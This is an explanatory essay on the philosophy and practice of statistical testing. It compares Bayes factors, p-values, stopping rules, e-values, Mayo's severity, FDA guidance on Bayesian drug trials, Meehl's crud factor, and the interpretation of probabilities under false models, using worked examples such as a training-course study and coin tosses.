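Jeffreys thought that science advances by taking simple laws seriously. Under a continuous prior, an effect of exactly zero has probability zero before and after the data, so no amount of evidence can support a law that says there is no effect. Giving the law a positive prior probability lets it gain support. Jeffreys also questioned the use of rejecting a hypothesis without some idea of what to put in its place.

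The psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Jeffrey Rouder have done the most to bring this approach into ordinary research. Rouder and colleagues published a Bayesian version of the t-test in 2009, with the Cauchy prior as the default, and Wagenmakers's group makes JASP, a free statistics program that includes it. They argue for the approach on practical as well as theoretical grounds, since researchers often want to show that something makes no difference and a significance test can't do that.

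Matthews (2011), in *What might judgment and decision making research be like*, tried the 2009 test on three published experiments about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

- In one, people were more confident in their estimates after seeing an anchor. The p-value was below 0.001, and the data were 42 times as probable under an effect.
- In another, payment for accuracy didn't change the effect of an anchor, as the researchers' theory predicted. They could report only "not significant", but BF01 was about 3.1, which counts as positive evidence for their theory.
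- In the last, people who saw an American footballer in a shirt numbered 94 thought he would play better than people who saw him with the number 54. The p-value was 0.041, but BF01 was 1.34, slightly in favour of no effect.

Matthews also found that with this prior, a p-value of 0.05 favours the null hypothesis in studies of 27 or more people, and a p-value of 0.01 does so in studies of 480 or more. He expected psychologists to find this disheartening.

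Aust, Wagenmakers and colleagues have since revived a shortcut from Jeffreys. For p-values below 0.10 and a default prior with a spread of about one standard deviation, BF01 is roughly 3p√n. For the course, this gives just under 1, close to the exact value of 1.01. Across 704 published t-tests, the shortcut came within a factor of three of the full calculation except in very small samples. Readers can therefore estimate a Bayes factor from a published p-value and sample size in a few seconds.

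In *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015), Christian Robert, a leading Bayesian statistician, argues that the field should move on from Bayes factors. He objects that nobody has properly justified the scale of the default Cauchy prior, and that there is no natural way to assign prior probabilities to models, especially when there are more than two. A Bayes factor doesn't require those prior probabilities, but it isn't a probability, so people have to rely on verbal labels such as "strong" to interpret it.

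Robert would replace the test with an estimate. For the course, he would assume that each person's gain comes from the no-effect model with probability α and from the some-effect model otherwise, and calculate a posterior for α. A posterior concentrated near 1 supports the no-effect model, and one near 0 supports the other. The researchers can use some vague priors that a Bayes factor rules out, and they get a measure of uncertainty as well as a best guess. But α describes an artificial mixture that neither side believes in, so it doesn't give the probability that the course works.

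Gelman, a Bayesian, also avoids Bayes factors. He thinks researchers misuse them in the same way as significance tests, and he prefers not to assign probabilities to whole models. His objections are strongest where a zero effect was never plausible. Jeffreys's argument still holds for theories that predict zero effect, and a Bayes factor reported over a range of priors is a reasonable way to test them.

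## Stopping rules, error rates and severity

A researcher suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it, and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads, and it depends on when she planned to stop tossing.

A researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. If she planned 12 tosses, the probability of 9 or more heads with a fair coin is 299/4096, so p = 0.073. If she instead planned to toss until the third tail, she would need 12 or more tosses only if the first 11 contained at most two tails. With a fair coin, that has probability 67/2048, so p = 0.033. At the 5% level, the same 12 tosses lead her to reject the fair coin if she planned to stop at the third tail, but not if she planned to toss 12 times.

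Lindley and Phillips (1976) made the case famous in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, and Bayesians have used it against p-values ever since.

### The likelihood principle

The probability that the coin lands heads is θ. If the researcher planned 12 tosses, the probability of 9 heads and 3 tails is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because 9 heads and 3 tails can come in 220 orders. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 orders, so the probability is 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

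The 220 and the 55 don't depend on θ, so they cancel in any comparison of two values of θ. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as from a fair one. The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the plan either. If the alternative treats every θ between 0.5 and 1 as equally plausible, BF01 is 0.37. *The likelihood principle*, a section of an online textbook, describes the two plans as having the same kernel, the part of the likelihood that contains θ.

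The likelihood principle is the claim that, within a given model, the likelihood function contains all the evidence in the data. It implies that two data sets with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence about the model's parameters. P-values violate this principle because they include the probabilities of results that nobody observed, and the researcher's sampling plan determines which results those are.

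Dienes imagines a psychologist who tests 20 people as planned, gets p = 0.08, tests 20 more, and gets p = 0.01 for all 40. He suspects that most researchers in this position have at some time simply reported the 0.01. Neyman and Pearson's rules don't allow this, because the psychologist had two chances to reject the null hypothesis. Someone who tests at the 5% level after 20 people and again after 40 will reject a true null hypothesis about 8.3% of the time.

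But the rules leave the psychologist with no good option. She can't reject the null hypothesis with a p-value of 0.08, nobody who had predicted an effect would accept the null on that evidence, and she isn't allowed to collect the data that would settle the question.

### The Bayesian argument

Dienes defends the likelihood principle with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers want to know how strongly the data justify believing each hypothesis, and this comes in degrees.
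2. Degrees of belief should fit together in two ways. How strongly you believe a claim should settle how strongly you believe its denial. How strongly you believe P, and how strongly you would believe Q if P were true, should settle how strongly you believe both.
3. Richard Cox proved in 1946 that degrees of belief which fit together like this must obey the rules of probability.
4. Bayes's theorem follows from those rules, and the data enter it only through the likelihood.
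5. The stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a constant, which cancels. So it can't affect what anyone should believe.

The last step requires that the decision to stop depended only on the data collected so far. If the researcher stopped because a friend told her the coin was loaded, the friend's tip is evidence too.

Most of the disagreement is about step 1, because the rest of the reasoning is hard to fault. Neyman didn't want a test to measure belief. Dienes accepts another idea of rationality as respectable, one associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, in which a belief is rational if it has survived serious criticism. He thinks Neyman and Pearson's tests suit that idea well. So when he calls significance testing irrational, he means it is irrational for people who want degrees of belief, and the surveys show that many researchers do.

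Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, argues from error rates instead. Suppose the training course's effect is either 0 or 0.4, and a coin toss decides whether the researchers get 25 people or 100. If they test at a one-sided 5% level either way, they miss a real effect 36% of the time with 25 people and 1% of the time with 100, or 18.5% on average. If they use 8.5% for the small study and 1.5% for the large one, their false alarm rate still averages 5%, but they miss a real effect only 14.9% of the time on average.

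Testing at 5% whatever the sample size is a mistake even by frequentist standards. Lindley shows that researchers can be sure of avoiding it only if they trade Type I errors against Type II errors at the same rate in every study. This means using the same likelihood-ratio cutoff every time, as a Bayesian with a fixed prior would. He concludes that the sample space, the set of results that could have occurred, doesn't matter once the data are in.

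Lindley also thinks that frequentists rarely know what their sample space is. An experimenter may end up with 43 plants because some died or the money ran out, and the statistician then calculates as if 43 had been planned. When frequentists ask Bayesians where they got their prior, he wants Bayesians to reply, "where did you get that sample space?"

This is a strong argument against using an alpha of 5% in every study. It's a less convincing argument for becoming a Bayesian, because a frequentist can lower alpha in larger studies and say that the trade-off between errors reflects how serious they are, not how probable the hypotheses are.

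### How peeking misleads people

In a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios and posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, but he thought this counted against them. If an investigator deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from the hypothesis, he argued, people who don't know this will be misled.

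Bayesians often argue that a stopping rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head, and so can't change what the data mean. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2014), a post on Mayo's blog, rejects this description. Stopping when the result looks good changes how often the procedure finds an effect that isn't there, whatever the experimenter was thinking. Physicists have a similar problem when they search a wide range of energies for a bump that might be a new particle, because searching more energies makes them more likely to find a bump by chance.

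Patra and Jha simulated how often repeated testing produces false positives. In their example, a school district tests a reading app by giving it to one group of pupils and not to another. The district compares the groups after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, for a maximum of 100 tests. It stops and announces an effect as soon as p is below 0.05. Patra and Jha simulated this study 20,000 times with an app that had no effect. The district announced an effect in 37.6% of runs, and in 19.5% of runs it did so by the time each group had 100 pupils. When it tested only once, at the end, the false positive rate was 5.1%.

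Under a flat prior, a two-sided p-value below 0.05 is equivalent to a posterior probability above 97.5% that the effect has a particular sign. A Bayesian who used a flat prior and stopped on reaching 97.5% would therefore have announced the same false effects in the same 37.6% of runs.

Bayesians can fairly reply that their probabilities come with a different guarantee. If researchers study many apps whose true effects follow the prior, about 95% of the claims to which they give 95% probability will be true, whatever stopping rule they used. The simulation breaks this condition because every app in it has an effect of exactly zero, a possibility to which a flat prior gives zero probability. But the guarantee offers little reassurance to a school district, which can't check whether the prior was right. Armitage's worry is reasonable for anyone who doubts the prior.

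### E-values

Patra and Jha also ran the simulation with a method based on e-values, which researchers have developed over the past decade for this situation. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Suppose each head multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, because 1.5 and 0.5 average to 1. After 9 heads and 3 tails, the gambler has about £4.80 (1.5⁹ × 0.5³).

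A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ending with £20 or more, because otherwise those wins alone would bring the average above £1. The same limit applies to e-values, so researchers who reject the null hypothesis only when the e-value reaches 20 will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. For an error rate of alpha, the cutoff is 1/alpha.

Checking the data repeatedly doesn't invalidate this, because no system for deciding when to leave a fair game makes it profitable on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and plans to quit on reaching £20 still ends with at most £1 on average, and so reaches £20 at most 1 time in 20, even if the game could go on forever. This result is called Ville's inequality. A running e-value that is safe to check at any time is called an e-process.

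In the reading-app simulation, an e-process with a cutoff of 20 gave false positives in 2.2% of runs. This is below the guaranteed maximum of 5% partly because the guarantee covers studies that never end, while the simulated studies had at most 1,000 pupils per group.

The price is power. When the app really did have an effect of 0.2, this is how often each method found it:

| Pupils per group | One test, planned for this size | E-process, checked every 10 pupils |
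|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52% | 21% |
| 400 | 81% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% |

Half of the e-process studies that found the effect did so by 390 pupils per group, so the district would often finish well before 1,000. Clinical trials usually do something in between, planning a few early looks with a stricter threshold for each. For example, the district could look once halfway through, stop if p is below about 0.005, and otherwise test at about 0.048 at the end. Its overall false alarm rate would stay at 5%.

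### When Bayes factors have the same protection

The gambler's £4.80 equals the likelihood ratio of 4.8 from the coin example because 1/BF01 is an e-value when the null hypothesis is simple, meaning that it gives an exact probability to every result.

If the null hypothesis is true, the average value of 1/BF01 is 1. This ratio is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Its average is the sum, over all possible results, of the ratio times the probability of that result under the null. The null probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum of the alternative's probabilities, and that is 1.

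If the null hypothesis is true, researchers have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting a BF01 of 0.05 or lower, which means the data are at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the null. This holds even if they check the result after every participant and stop when they like it. The statistician Leonard Savage made the same point in 1962 with a factor of 10. At least nine in ten researchers who try to reach that factor against a true null hypothesis will never succeed, however long they continue. Dienes concludes that Bayesians can collect as much data as they like and stop whenever they like.

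The evidence required is much stronger than usual, though. With 50 people on the training course and a prior spread of 0.5, BF01 reaches 0.05 only if the average gain is at least 0.43, about three standard errors from zero. The observed gain of 0.283 gives a BF01 of 0.58, or an e-value of 1.7.

The protection also fails in several common situations:

- **The null hypothesis is composite.** Suppose the null hypothesis is that the course has a zero or negative effect, with a wide, symmetric prior. Then BF01 falls to 0.05 when the one-sided p-value is about 0.048, and if the true effect is exactly zero, researchers who keep checking are certain to get there eventually. A similar problem can arise when the null hypothesis leaves something else unknown, such as the standard deviation. Patra and Jha report that special priors solve it in some of these cases, but that some widely used default priors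 don't.
- **The prior depends on the sample size.** The gambler would then be changing past bets as the game goes on.
- **Researchers choose the alternative after seeing the data.** If they always compare zero with the best-fitting effect, the likelihood ratio will pass 20 sooner or later.
- **Researchers choose among many results.** The limit of 1 in 20 applies to each e-value separately. For a study with 20 outcomes, one method of correction requires an e-value of 400 if only one outcome stands out.

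The stopping rule never changes the Bayes factor, but only some Bayes factors limit how often peeking at the data produces a false alarm. The popular claim that Bayesians can ignore stopping rules is therefore partly right.

### Severity

Mayo thinks that error rates matter for a reason beyond the long run. They show how well a test has probed a claim. On her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, which requires two things:

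1. The data fit the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that fits it less well.

The probability in the second condition is the severity. Take the claim that the course's effect is greater than some value μ₁. A result that fits the claim less well is a smaller average gain, so

severity = probability of an average gain of 0.283 or less, if the true effect is μ₁ = Φ((0.283 − μ₁) / 0.141)

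where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. The calculation uses an effect of exactly μ₁ because that is the hardest way for the claim to be false. If the true effect were smaller still, a low average would be even more probable.

| Claim about the course's effect | Severity |
|---|---|
| Greater than 0 | 0.98 |
| Greater than 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Greater than 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Greater than 0.283 | 0.50 |
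| Greater than 0.4 | 0.20 |

The data are good evidence that the course helps at all, fairly good evidence that its effect is above 0.1, and poor evidence that it is above 0.2. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) recommends always reporting at least one claim that the data do not support, so that readers don't take a significant result as proof of a large effect. In the study of 5,000 people with an average gain of 0.028, the claim that the effect is above zero has a severity of 0.98, as in the course study, but the claim that it is above 0.05 has a severity of only 0.06.

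Severity is also useful for results that aren't significant. If 50 people had gained 0.1 on average, the researchers couldn't have rejected an effect of zero. The claim that the effect is less than 0.4 would still have had a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it is less than 0.2 would have had a severity of only 0.76.

### Why Mayo says that severity isn't probability

Under a flat prior, the course's effect has a 0.90 probability of being above 0.1 and a 0.72 probability of being above 0.2. These probabilities must equal the severities because the bell curve is symmetric. The severity is the area below 0.283 under a curve centred on μ₁, and the flat-prior probability is the area above μ₁ under the same curve centred on 0.283.

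Mayo denies that severity and posterior probability mean the same thing. Severity measures how well the study has tested a claim, and posterior probability measures how believable the claim is. The two diverge when the study or the prior changes.

In Häggström's grandmother study, the p-value of 0.016, taken alone, would suggest a severity of 0.98 for the claim of an effect. But with 24 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value that small is about one in three, so the severity is only about 0.68. A posterior calculated from the headline comparison alone would be the same whether the researchers had run 24 tests or one.

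In the medical test, a positive result fits the claim that the patient is ill, and a healthy person would have tested negative 98% of the time, so the claim passes with a severity of 0.98. But the prior probability of the disease is so low that the patient has only a 32% probability of being ill, and a doctor needs that probability to choose a treatment.

Mayo can answer that a scientific hypothesis isn't drawn from a population with a known share of true hypotheses, the way a patient is drawn from a population with a known rate of disease. That's a good reason not to invent a precise prior, but it doesn't make the prior irrelevant. A severity of 0.98 for the claim that a homeopathic remedy with no active ingredient works should be less convincing than the same severity for an ordinary painkiller. In practice, people already misread p-values as probabilities of hypotheses, and a severity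 of 0.98 looks much more like such a probability.

Christian Robert raised a different objection in *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book Mayo co-edited. He didn't see why a small p-value would show that a claim had passed a severe test, or, if it did, why a Bayes factor wouldn't show the same.

### Mayo's case against Bayes factor tests

Mayo's 2025 paper is partly an answer to that question. Her main target is a 2023 article by the philosophers Noah van Dongen and Jan Sprenger and the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who tried to give a Bayesian account of severe testing. All three agree with Popper and Mayo that severity matters. But they accept the likelihood principle, and they say that once the data are in, a Bayesian assesses the evidence the same way whether or not the test was severe. They regard a strong test mainly as one that compares specific hypotheses making clearly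 different predictions.

Mayo has two objections. One is that a Bayes factor takes no account of how researchers found their hypothesis. She quotes the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis that fits the data better, namely that things had to turn out just as they did. A Bayesian can say that such a rival has a tiny prior probability, as with the pack made entirely of fours of clubs.

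Dienes makes the same reply about multiple testing, with a story about Tibetan monks looking for the reincarnation of a lama. They ask 21 children to pick the lama's walking stick out of 21 sticks, and one child succeeds. If they were all guessing, there would be a 64% chance of at least one success, so a frequentist isn't impressed. The Bayes factor for the successful child is 21 to 1, but the other 20 children have been ruled out. If each child was equally likely to be the lama beforehand, the monks should be as confident as before that the group contains the lama, and they now know which child it would be.

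This is a good answer when everyone knows about all 21 children, but it doesn't help readers of a journal that reports only on the child who succeeded. No method can weigh data that selective reporting leaves out. Frequentists add the habit of asking how many children there were.

Mayo's other objection is that a Bayes factor compares only two hypotheses, which may both be wrong. Van Dongen and his colleagues give the example of a single white swan, which is infinitely better evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black". But one swan tells us almost nothing about whether the true figure is 90%. Even if only 30% of the swans in a large sample were white, the data would still favour 90% over 0%.

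The same thing can happen with the training course. Suppose the average gain is 0.35 and the only hypotheses are an effect of 0 and an effect of 0.5. The data are then 12 times as probable under 0.5. But the severity for the claim that the effect is at least 0.5 is only 0.14, because a course that good would usually give a higher average. The Bayes factor is correct, but the comparison is too narrow. A Bayesian can avoid this by spreading the alternative over many effect sizes or by estimating the effect instead. Mayo says she objects to Bayes factor tests, not to all Bayesian inference.

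Van Dongen and his colleagues criticise severity using one of Mayo's examples, in which researchers measure an average water temperature of 152 degrees with a standard error of 1, when 150 is normal. The claim that the true temperature is above 153 has a severity of 0.16. Van Dongen's group objects that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100, so it doesn't depend on the value the researchers were testing against. Mayo replies that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would make her suspect the thermometer. She adds that a result as low as 152 would be unremarkable if the true temperature were 153, so nobody should infer from it that the temperature is above 153, whatever the normal temperature is. She seems right about this, because the distance between 152 and 100 has no bearing on whether the water is hotter than 153.

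Mayo asks only that researchers who use Bayes factor tests also report severity. Some of these tests already limit error rates, by the e-value argument, but that guarantee doesn't cover a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data. Reporting severity would therefore be useful in the cases where researchers had the most freedom to choose what to test.

### Bayesian drug trials and error rates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to settle this question in practice, because companies want to use Bayesian methods to show that their drugs work. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), describes when they can.

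In an ordinary trial, the agency almost always expects the chance of falsely finding a benefit on any of the main outcomes to be at most 2.5%. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum, a, is above a cutoff, c. The draft describes several ways of choosing a and c. One is to set them so that the trial keeps the usual 2.5% error rate, often by simulating thousands of trials of a useless drug and raising c until few enough succeed. The agency thinks this may suit trials that use Bayesian methods only to manage a complicated design, or that start from a vague prior.

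It makes less sense when a company wants to use earlier evidence, as the maker of Rebyota did. The final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for a recurring gut infection, formally included data from an earlier trial. The FDA approved Rebyota in 2022.

Suppose an earlier study of the training course found an average gain of 0.2 among 50 people, and researchers use that result as the prior for a new study of 50 people. They will call the course a success if the posterior probability of a positive effect is above 97.5%. They then need an average gain of only 0.192 in the new study, instead of 0.277 without the prior. If the course does nothing, the new study will reach 0.192 about 8.7% of the time. To bring this error rate back to 2.5%, the researchers would have to raise the cutoff to 99.15%, which again requires an average gain of 0.277. In this simple case, keeping the usual error rate means the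 earlier study has no effect on the decision.

The draft allows companies to agree with the FDA that a trial doesn't need the usual error rate. The agency then wants other measures of performance, such as the proportion of successful trials in which the drug really works, calculated under a range of priors, including pessimistic ones. The FDA notes that frequentists count false positives among trials of useless drugs, whereas Bayesians count them among successful trials. Alpha and the false share differ in the same way in the example of 1,000 hypotheses.

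Ji (2026) says in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that the effects of tying a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate are still unclear. He cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who objects to combining them because the people making the decision need the probability that the drug works, not the long-run error rate. But the FDA has reason to be careful about priors. Companies tend to run a larger trial when a small one looks good, so the small trial's estimate is probably too high, for the same reason that estimates selected for significance are. Checking how often a useless drug would pass the Bayesian rule is one way to protect against an optimistic prior.

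The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. In March, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* that drug companies wanted the FDA to say explicitly that Bayesian methods are acceptable beyond rare diseases and medicines for children, and to give more examples of what it expects.

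## Hypotheses that are neither simply true nor simply false

Significance tests, Bayes factors and severity all start from a hypothesis that is either true or false. Critics often object that scientific hypotheses are rarely like that, but they can mean quite different things by it:

- An effect of exactly zero almost never occurs, so rejecting it teaches us nothing.
- Every statistical model simplifies the world, so researchers know their model is false before they collect any data.
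- Many claims, such as "the course works", are too vague or too approximate to be simply true or false.

The objection that effects are almost never exactly zero mostly affects significance tests and Bayes factors. The objection that all models are false is most serious for Bayesians, who want the probability that a hypothesis is true. Vague hypotheses are a problem for both significance testing and Bayesian assessment.

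### Is any effect exactly zero?

Leinster (2010), in *Fetishizing p-Values*, points out that no real coin is perfectly fair, so anyone who tosses one often enough can reject the hypothesis that it is fair. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, about two million tosses give an 80% chance of a significant result, even though the coin is fair enough to decide who kicks off a match.

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that the difference between two groups of people is almost never exactly zero. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he asks whether a father's religion is related to how fast his child can name colours. Even these seemingly unrelated things could be linked through social class, which correlates with religion, vocabulary and the wish to please a teacher. For the difference between two religious groups to be exactly zero, all such influences would have to be equal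 in both groups or cancel out perfectly.

Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data to support this from a 1966 questionnaire given to 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors, which asked about their families, hobbies, religion and plans. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, reports that when they compared 15 variables with one another, all 105 pairs were significantly related. When they counted each hobby and club separately, they had 45 variables, and 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. A typical variable was related to 41 of the other 44. For example, 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutherans.

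With 57,000 people, a correlation of only 0.008 (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) is significant at the 5% level, so the number of significant pairs doesn't show that the relationships were large. But a gap of 15 percentage points is not small, and Meehl insisted that such findings were real, not false positives.

Cohen also held that the null hypothesis is always false, and the statistician John Tukey wrote in 1991 that the effects of two treatments always differ in some decimal place. *The Null Hypothesis is Always Wrong* (2026), a post on a biology blog, makes the same claim about living things, arguing that no two populations are identical for any trait.

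If they are right, a significant result shows only that the sample was large enough to detect the effect. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writing on this subject, includes an example from a textbook by William Hays. A thousand children learn to read by one method and a thousand by another, and their average scores are 147.21 and 147.64. The difference is almost three standard errors, yet about 45% of the children taught by the better method score below the other group's average.

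### Meehl's paradox

Researchers might answer that they never cared whether an effect was exactly zero, and that they reject that hypothesis only to support a theory. Meehl's main argument is that this makes things worse, because a better study makes it easier for a weak theory to pass the test.

Suppose two psychologists have theories about why the training course should raise scores. One predicts an average gain of exactly 0.25, and the other predicts only that there will be a gain. Both theories are wrong. The true gain is 0.1, because people do slightly better the second time they sit a test. The exact theory is retained if the observed gain doesn't differ significantly from 0.25, while the vague theory counts as "confirmed" if the observed gain is significantly above zero.

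| People in the study | Chance that the exact theory survives | Chance that the vague theory gets confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 11% |
| 500 | 8% | 61% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

More data make a test harder for an exact theory to pass and easier for a vague one. Meehl thought that physics mostly had exact theories and that the softer parts of psychology mostly had vague ones. Both sciences use the same mathematics, but physicists make their own theory the null hypothesis, while psychologists make theirs the alternative.

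In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), Gelman says that physicists learn something when they finally reject a model, as astronomers did when they replaced circular orbits with ellipses. He says that psychologists who reject a hypothesis nobody believed learn only that they now have enough data to estimate something more complicated.

To work out how often a worthless theory would succeed, Meehl imagines drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another and pairing them at random. If no effect is exactly zero, a perfectly precise study would find a difference in the predicted direction, and so support a worthless theory, half the time. He compares this with a theory of the weather that "successfully" predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

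Real studies are less precise, so Meehl later worked out a more realistic figure. He called the background level of correlation in a field its crud factor. Suppose that any two variables in a field typically have a correlation of 0.30, and a researcher picks a theory, two variables and a predicted direction at random. People who score high and people who score low on one variable will then differ by about half a standard deviation on the other. With 37 people in each group, which Meehl judged typical of the journals, a one-sided test would detect this difference about 64% of the time if the predicted direction is right. The direction is right half the time, so the worthless theory passes about one test in three, compared with the one in 20 that the usual threshold would lead readers to expect.

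Nobody had measured the crud factor properly, and the 0.30 was only Meehl's plausible guess. Lykken suggested 0.20 in 1968, which brings the figure down to about one in five. But with 1,000 people in each group, the figure is close to one in two under either guess.

The paradox also applies to a Bayes factor that compares "no effect" with "some effect". In the study of 5,000 people with an average gain of 0.028, BF01 favoured the null hypothesis. If the true effect is 0.028, a study of a million people would overwhelmingly favour "some effect", and the result could be cited as support for any theory that predicted a gain.

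### Where zero is a serious possibility

One reply, from Schimmack, is that significance tests settle an effect's direction. *The Earth is Flat* (2019), on his blog, adds that the direction is often not obvious in advance. Everyone can guess that the numbers of left-handed and right-handed people differ, but somebody had to find out which group is larger. This answers Cohen well but doesn't answer Meehl, who assumed directional tests from the start and showed that a worthless theory still gets the direction right half the time.

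It also matters whether researchers assigned people to groups at random. Meehl's best examples compare groups that already differ in many ways, such as Baptists and Lutherans. With random assignment, those differences average out. In the anthology, Oakes (1975, not the Oakes who surveyed psychologists about p-values) cites a trial of special teaching in reading and mathematics that found no significant difference in achievement between 13,000 pupils in the treatment group and 10,000 in the control group. If the pupils' results were independent, a trial of that size would usually have detected an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

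This counts against the claim that a large sample always leads to rejection, though no study could show that the effect was exactly zero. Meehl himself was less sure about experiments. In 1967 he expected almost any treatment to have some slight influence, but by 1990 he limited his argument to research that depends on preexisting differences between people. Lykken thought this was too cautious.

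Finally, a telepathy effect of zero is credible, but the experiment may still be imperfect. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1950 that it may be impossible to design a telepathy experiment in which the chance of a correct guess is exactly one half. With enough trials, a slight bias in the card shuffling would lead researchers to reject the null hypothesis.

*In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test* also disputes Cohen's claim that the null is always false. Its abstract says there may be good reasons to give up the test, but that this is not one of them. I'd make the narrower claim that a point null is a sensible hypothesis in randomised experiments on doubtful treatments, but a poor one in surveys.

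### Testing for an effect that matters

Researchers can also test whether an effect is close to zero instead of exactly zero. In an equivalence test, they first choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, say 0.1 standard deviations. They then test two null hypotheses, that the true effect is 0.1 or more and that it is −0.1 or less. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect is too small to matter. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann explained the reasoning in 1954. They wrote that nobody believes the sex ratio is exactly the same in two populations, so we should want to reject equality only if the ratios differ enough to matter.

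In the study of 5,000 people, the average gain of 0.028 was about five standard errors below 0.1 and nine above −0.1. The researchers can reject both a gain of 0.1 or more and a loss of 0.1 or more, although a test of zero effect on the same data gave p = 0.05.

Equivalence tests need large samples. A study of 50 people can't show that an effect is smaller than 0.1, whatever the data, because its standard error is 0.141. The researchers would need at least 271 people to have any chance of showing it, and about 860 to have an 80% chance if the true effect were zero.

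Researchers can also test whether the effect is large enough to matter, with the null hypothesis that it is 0.1 or less. For the original 50 people, the p-value is 0.098, so the result that was significant against zero isn't significant against 0.1. Serlin and Lapsley proposed a similar idea, the good-enough principle, in their 1985 reply to Meehl, *Rationality in Psychological Research*. They argued that researchers should say in advance how close to a prediction is close enough, so that a larger study no longer guarantees a rejection.

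Testing against a smallest effect of interest deals with trivial effects, and Bayesians can do the same with a region of practical equivalence. It doesn't fully deal with the crud factor. If unrelated groups commonly differ by half a standard deviation, a worthless theory will easily pass a test against 0.1 standard deviations whenever it guesses the direction correctly. Lykken wanted each field to measure its background correlations and require a theory's predicted relationship to exceed that level. Researchers who know the level can set their smallest effect of interest above it.

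### Models that everyone knows are false

A statistical model includes many assumptions besides its claim about one effect. The model for the course includes a bell curve for people's gains, and no real set of gains follows a bell curve exactly. In 1938 the statistician Joseph Berkson wrote that if anyone fitted a bell curve to 200,000 real observations of anything, a test of the fit would reject it. He concluded that testing a smaller sample is pointless, since we already know the result for a large one.

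George Box wrote that all models are false but some are useful. This is a fairly small problem for significance testers, because a p-value describes what would happen if the model were true, and nobody has to believe that it is. It is a bigger problem for Bayesians, because their probabilities are supposed to be probabilities that hypotheses are true.

Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, calls this the interpretive problem. The argument goes as follows:

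1. A Bayesian shares a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses in a model. This assumes that one of them is true.
2. The researchers know that none of them is true.
3. So each hypothesis should have a probability of 0.
4. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays there whatever the data.

Bayesians don't give all their hypotheses a probability of 0, because then they would never learn anything. But it isn't clear what they mean when they say a hypothesis they know is false has a probability of 0.4.

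### The mass of an object and the slope of a line

A false model doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose someone weighs an object and assumes that the scale's errors follow a bell curve, which is slightly wrong. The object still has a mass, so "The mass is 2 kg" is true or false whatever the errors look like. It therefore makes sense to give that statement a probability of 0.4, although the probability may be inaccurate if the assumption is badly wrong.

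Now suppose the researchers want to know how rainfall depends on air pressure, and they assume that the relationship is a straight line. The slope of the line is the change in rainfall for each unit of pressure. If the real relationship is a curve, this rate varies with pressure, so no single slope is the true one. Vassend says that such a slope exists only inside its model.

The training course has quantities of both kinds. The average effect on a given group of people is like the mass, since the group has an average gain however the gains are distributed. But the researchers might also vary the length of the course and fit a straight line to find the gain per hour. If early hours help more than later ones, there is no single gain per hour, and it is hard to say what a 40% probability for one value would mean.

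Frequentists can't entirely avoid this problem. A confidence interval can't contain a slope's true value if the slope has none. They usually answer that the interval is for the slope of the straight line that would best fit data on everyone. This is reasonable, but it replaces the true slope with the best available one, and Bayesians have to do something similar.

### What a probability of 0.4 could mean

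Bayes's theorem needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, so the problem can't be fixed just by giving the probability to a different claim, such as "a slope of 2 is the best slope". The hypothesis "rain follows a line with a slope of 2, with errors of this size" gives a probability to every possible set of data, but the claim about the best slope does not, because it leaves open what the real curve looks like.

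Another idea is to use the probability that a slope is approximately true, but these probabilities can add up to more than 1 because several slopes can be approximately true at once. For example, if 2.0 and 2.1 are both close enough, each could have a probability near 1.

Vassend proposes interpreting a probability of 0.4 for a hypothesis as a 0.4 probability that it is closer to the truth than the others under consideration. Usually only one hypothesis is the closest, so the probabilities can add up to 1 even if all the hypotheses are false.

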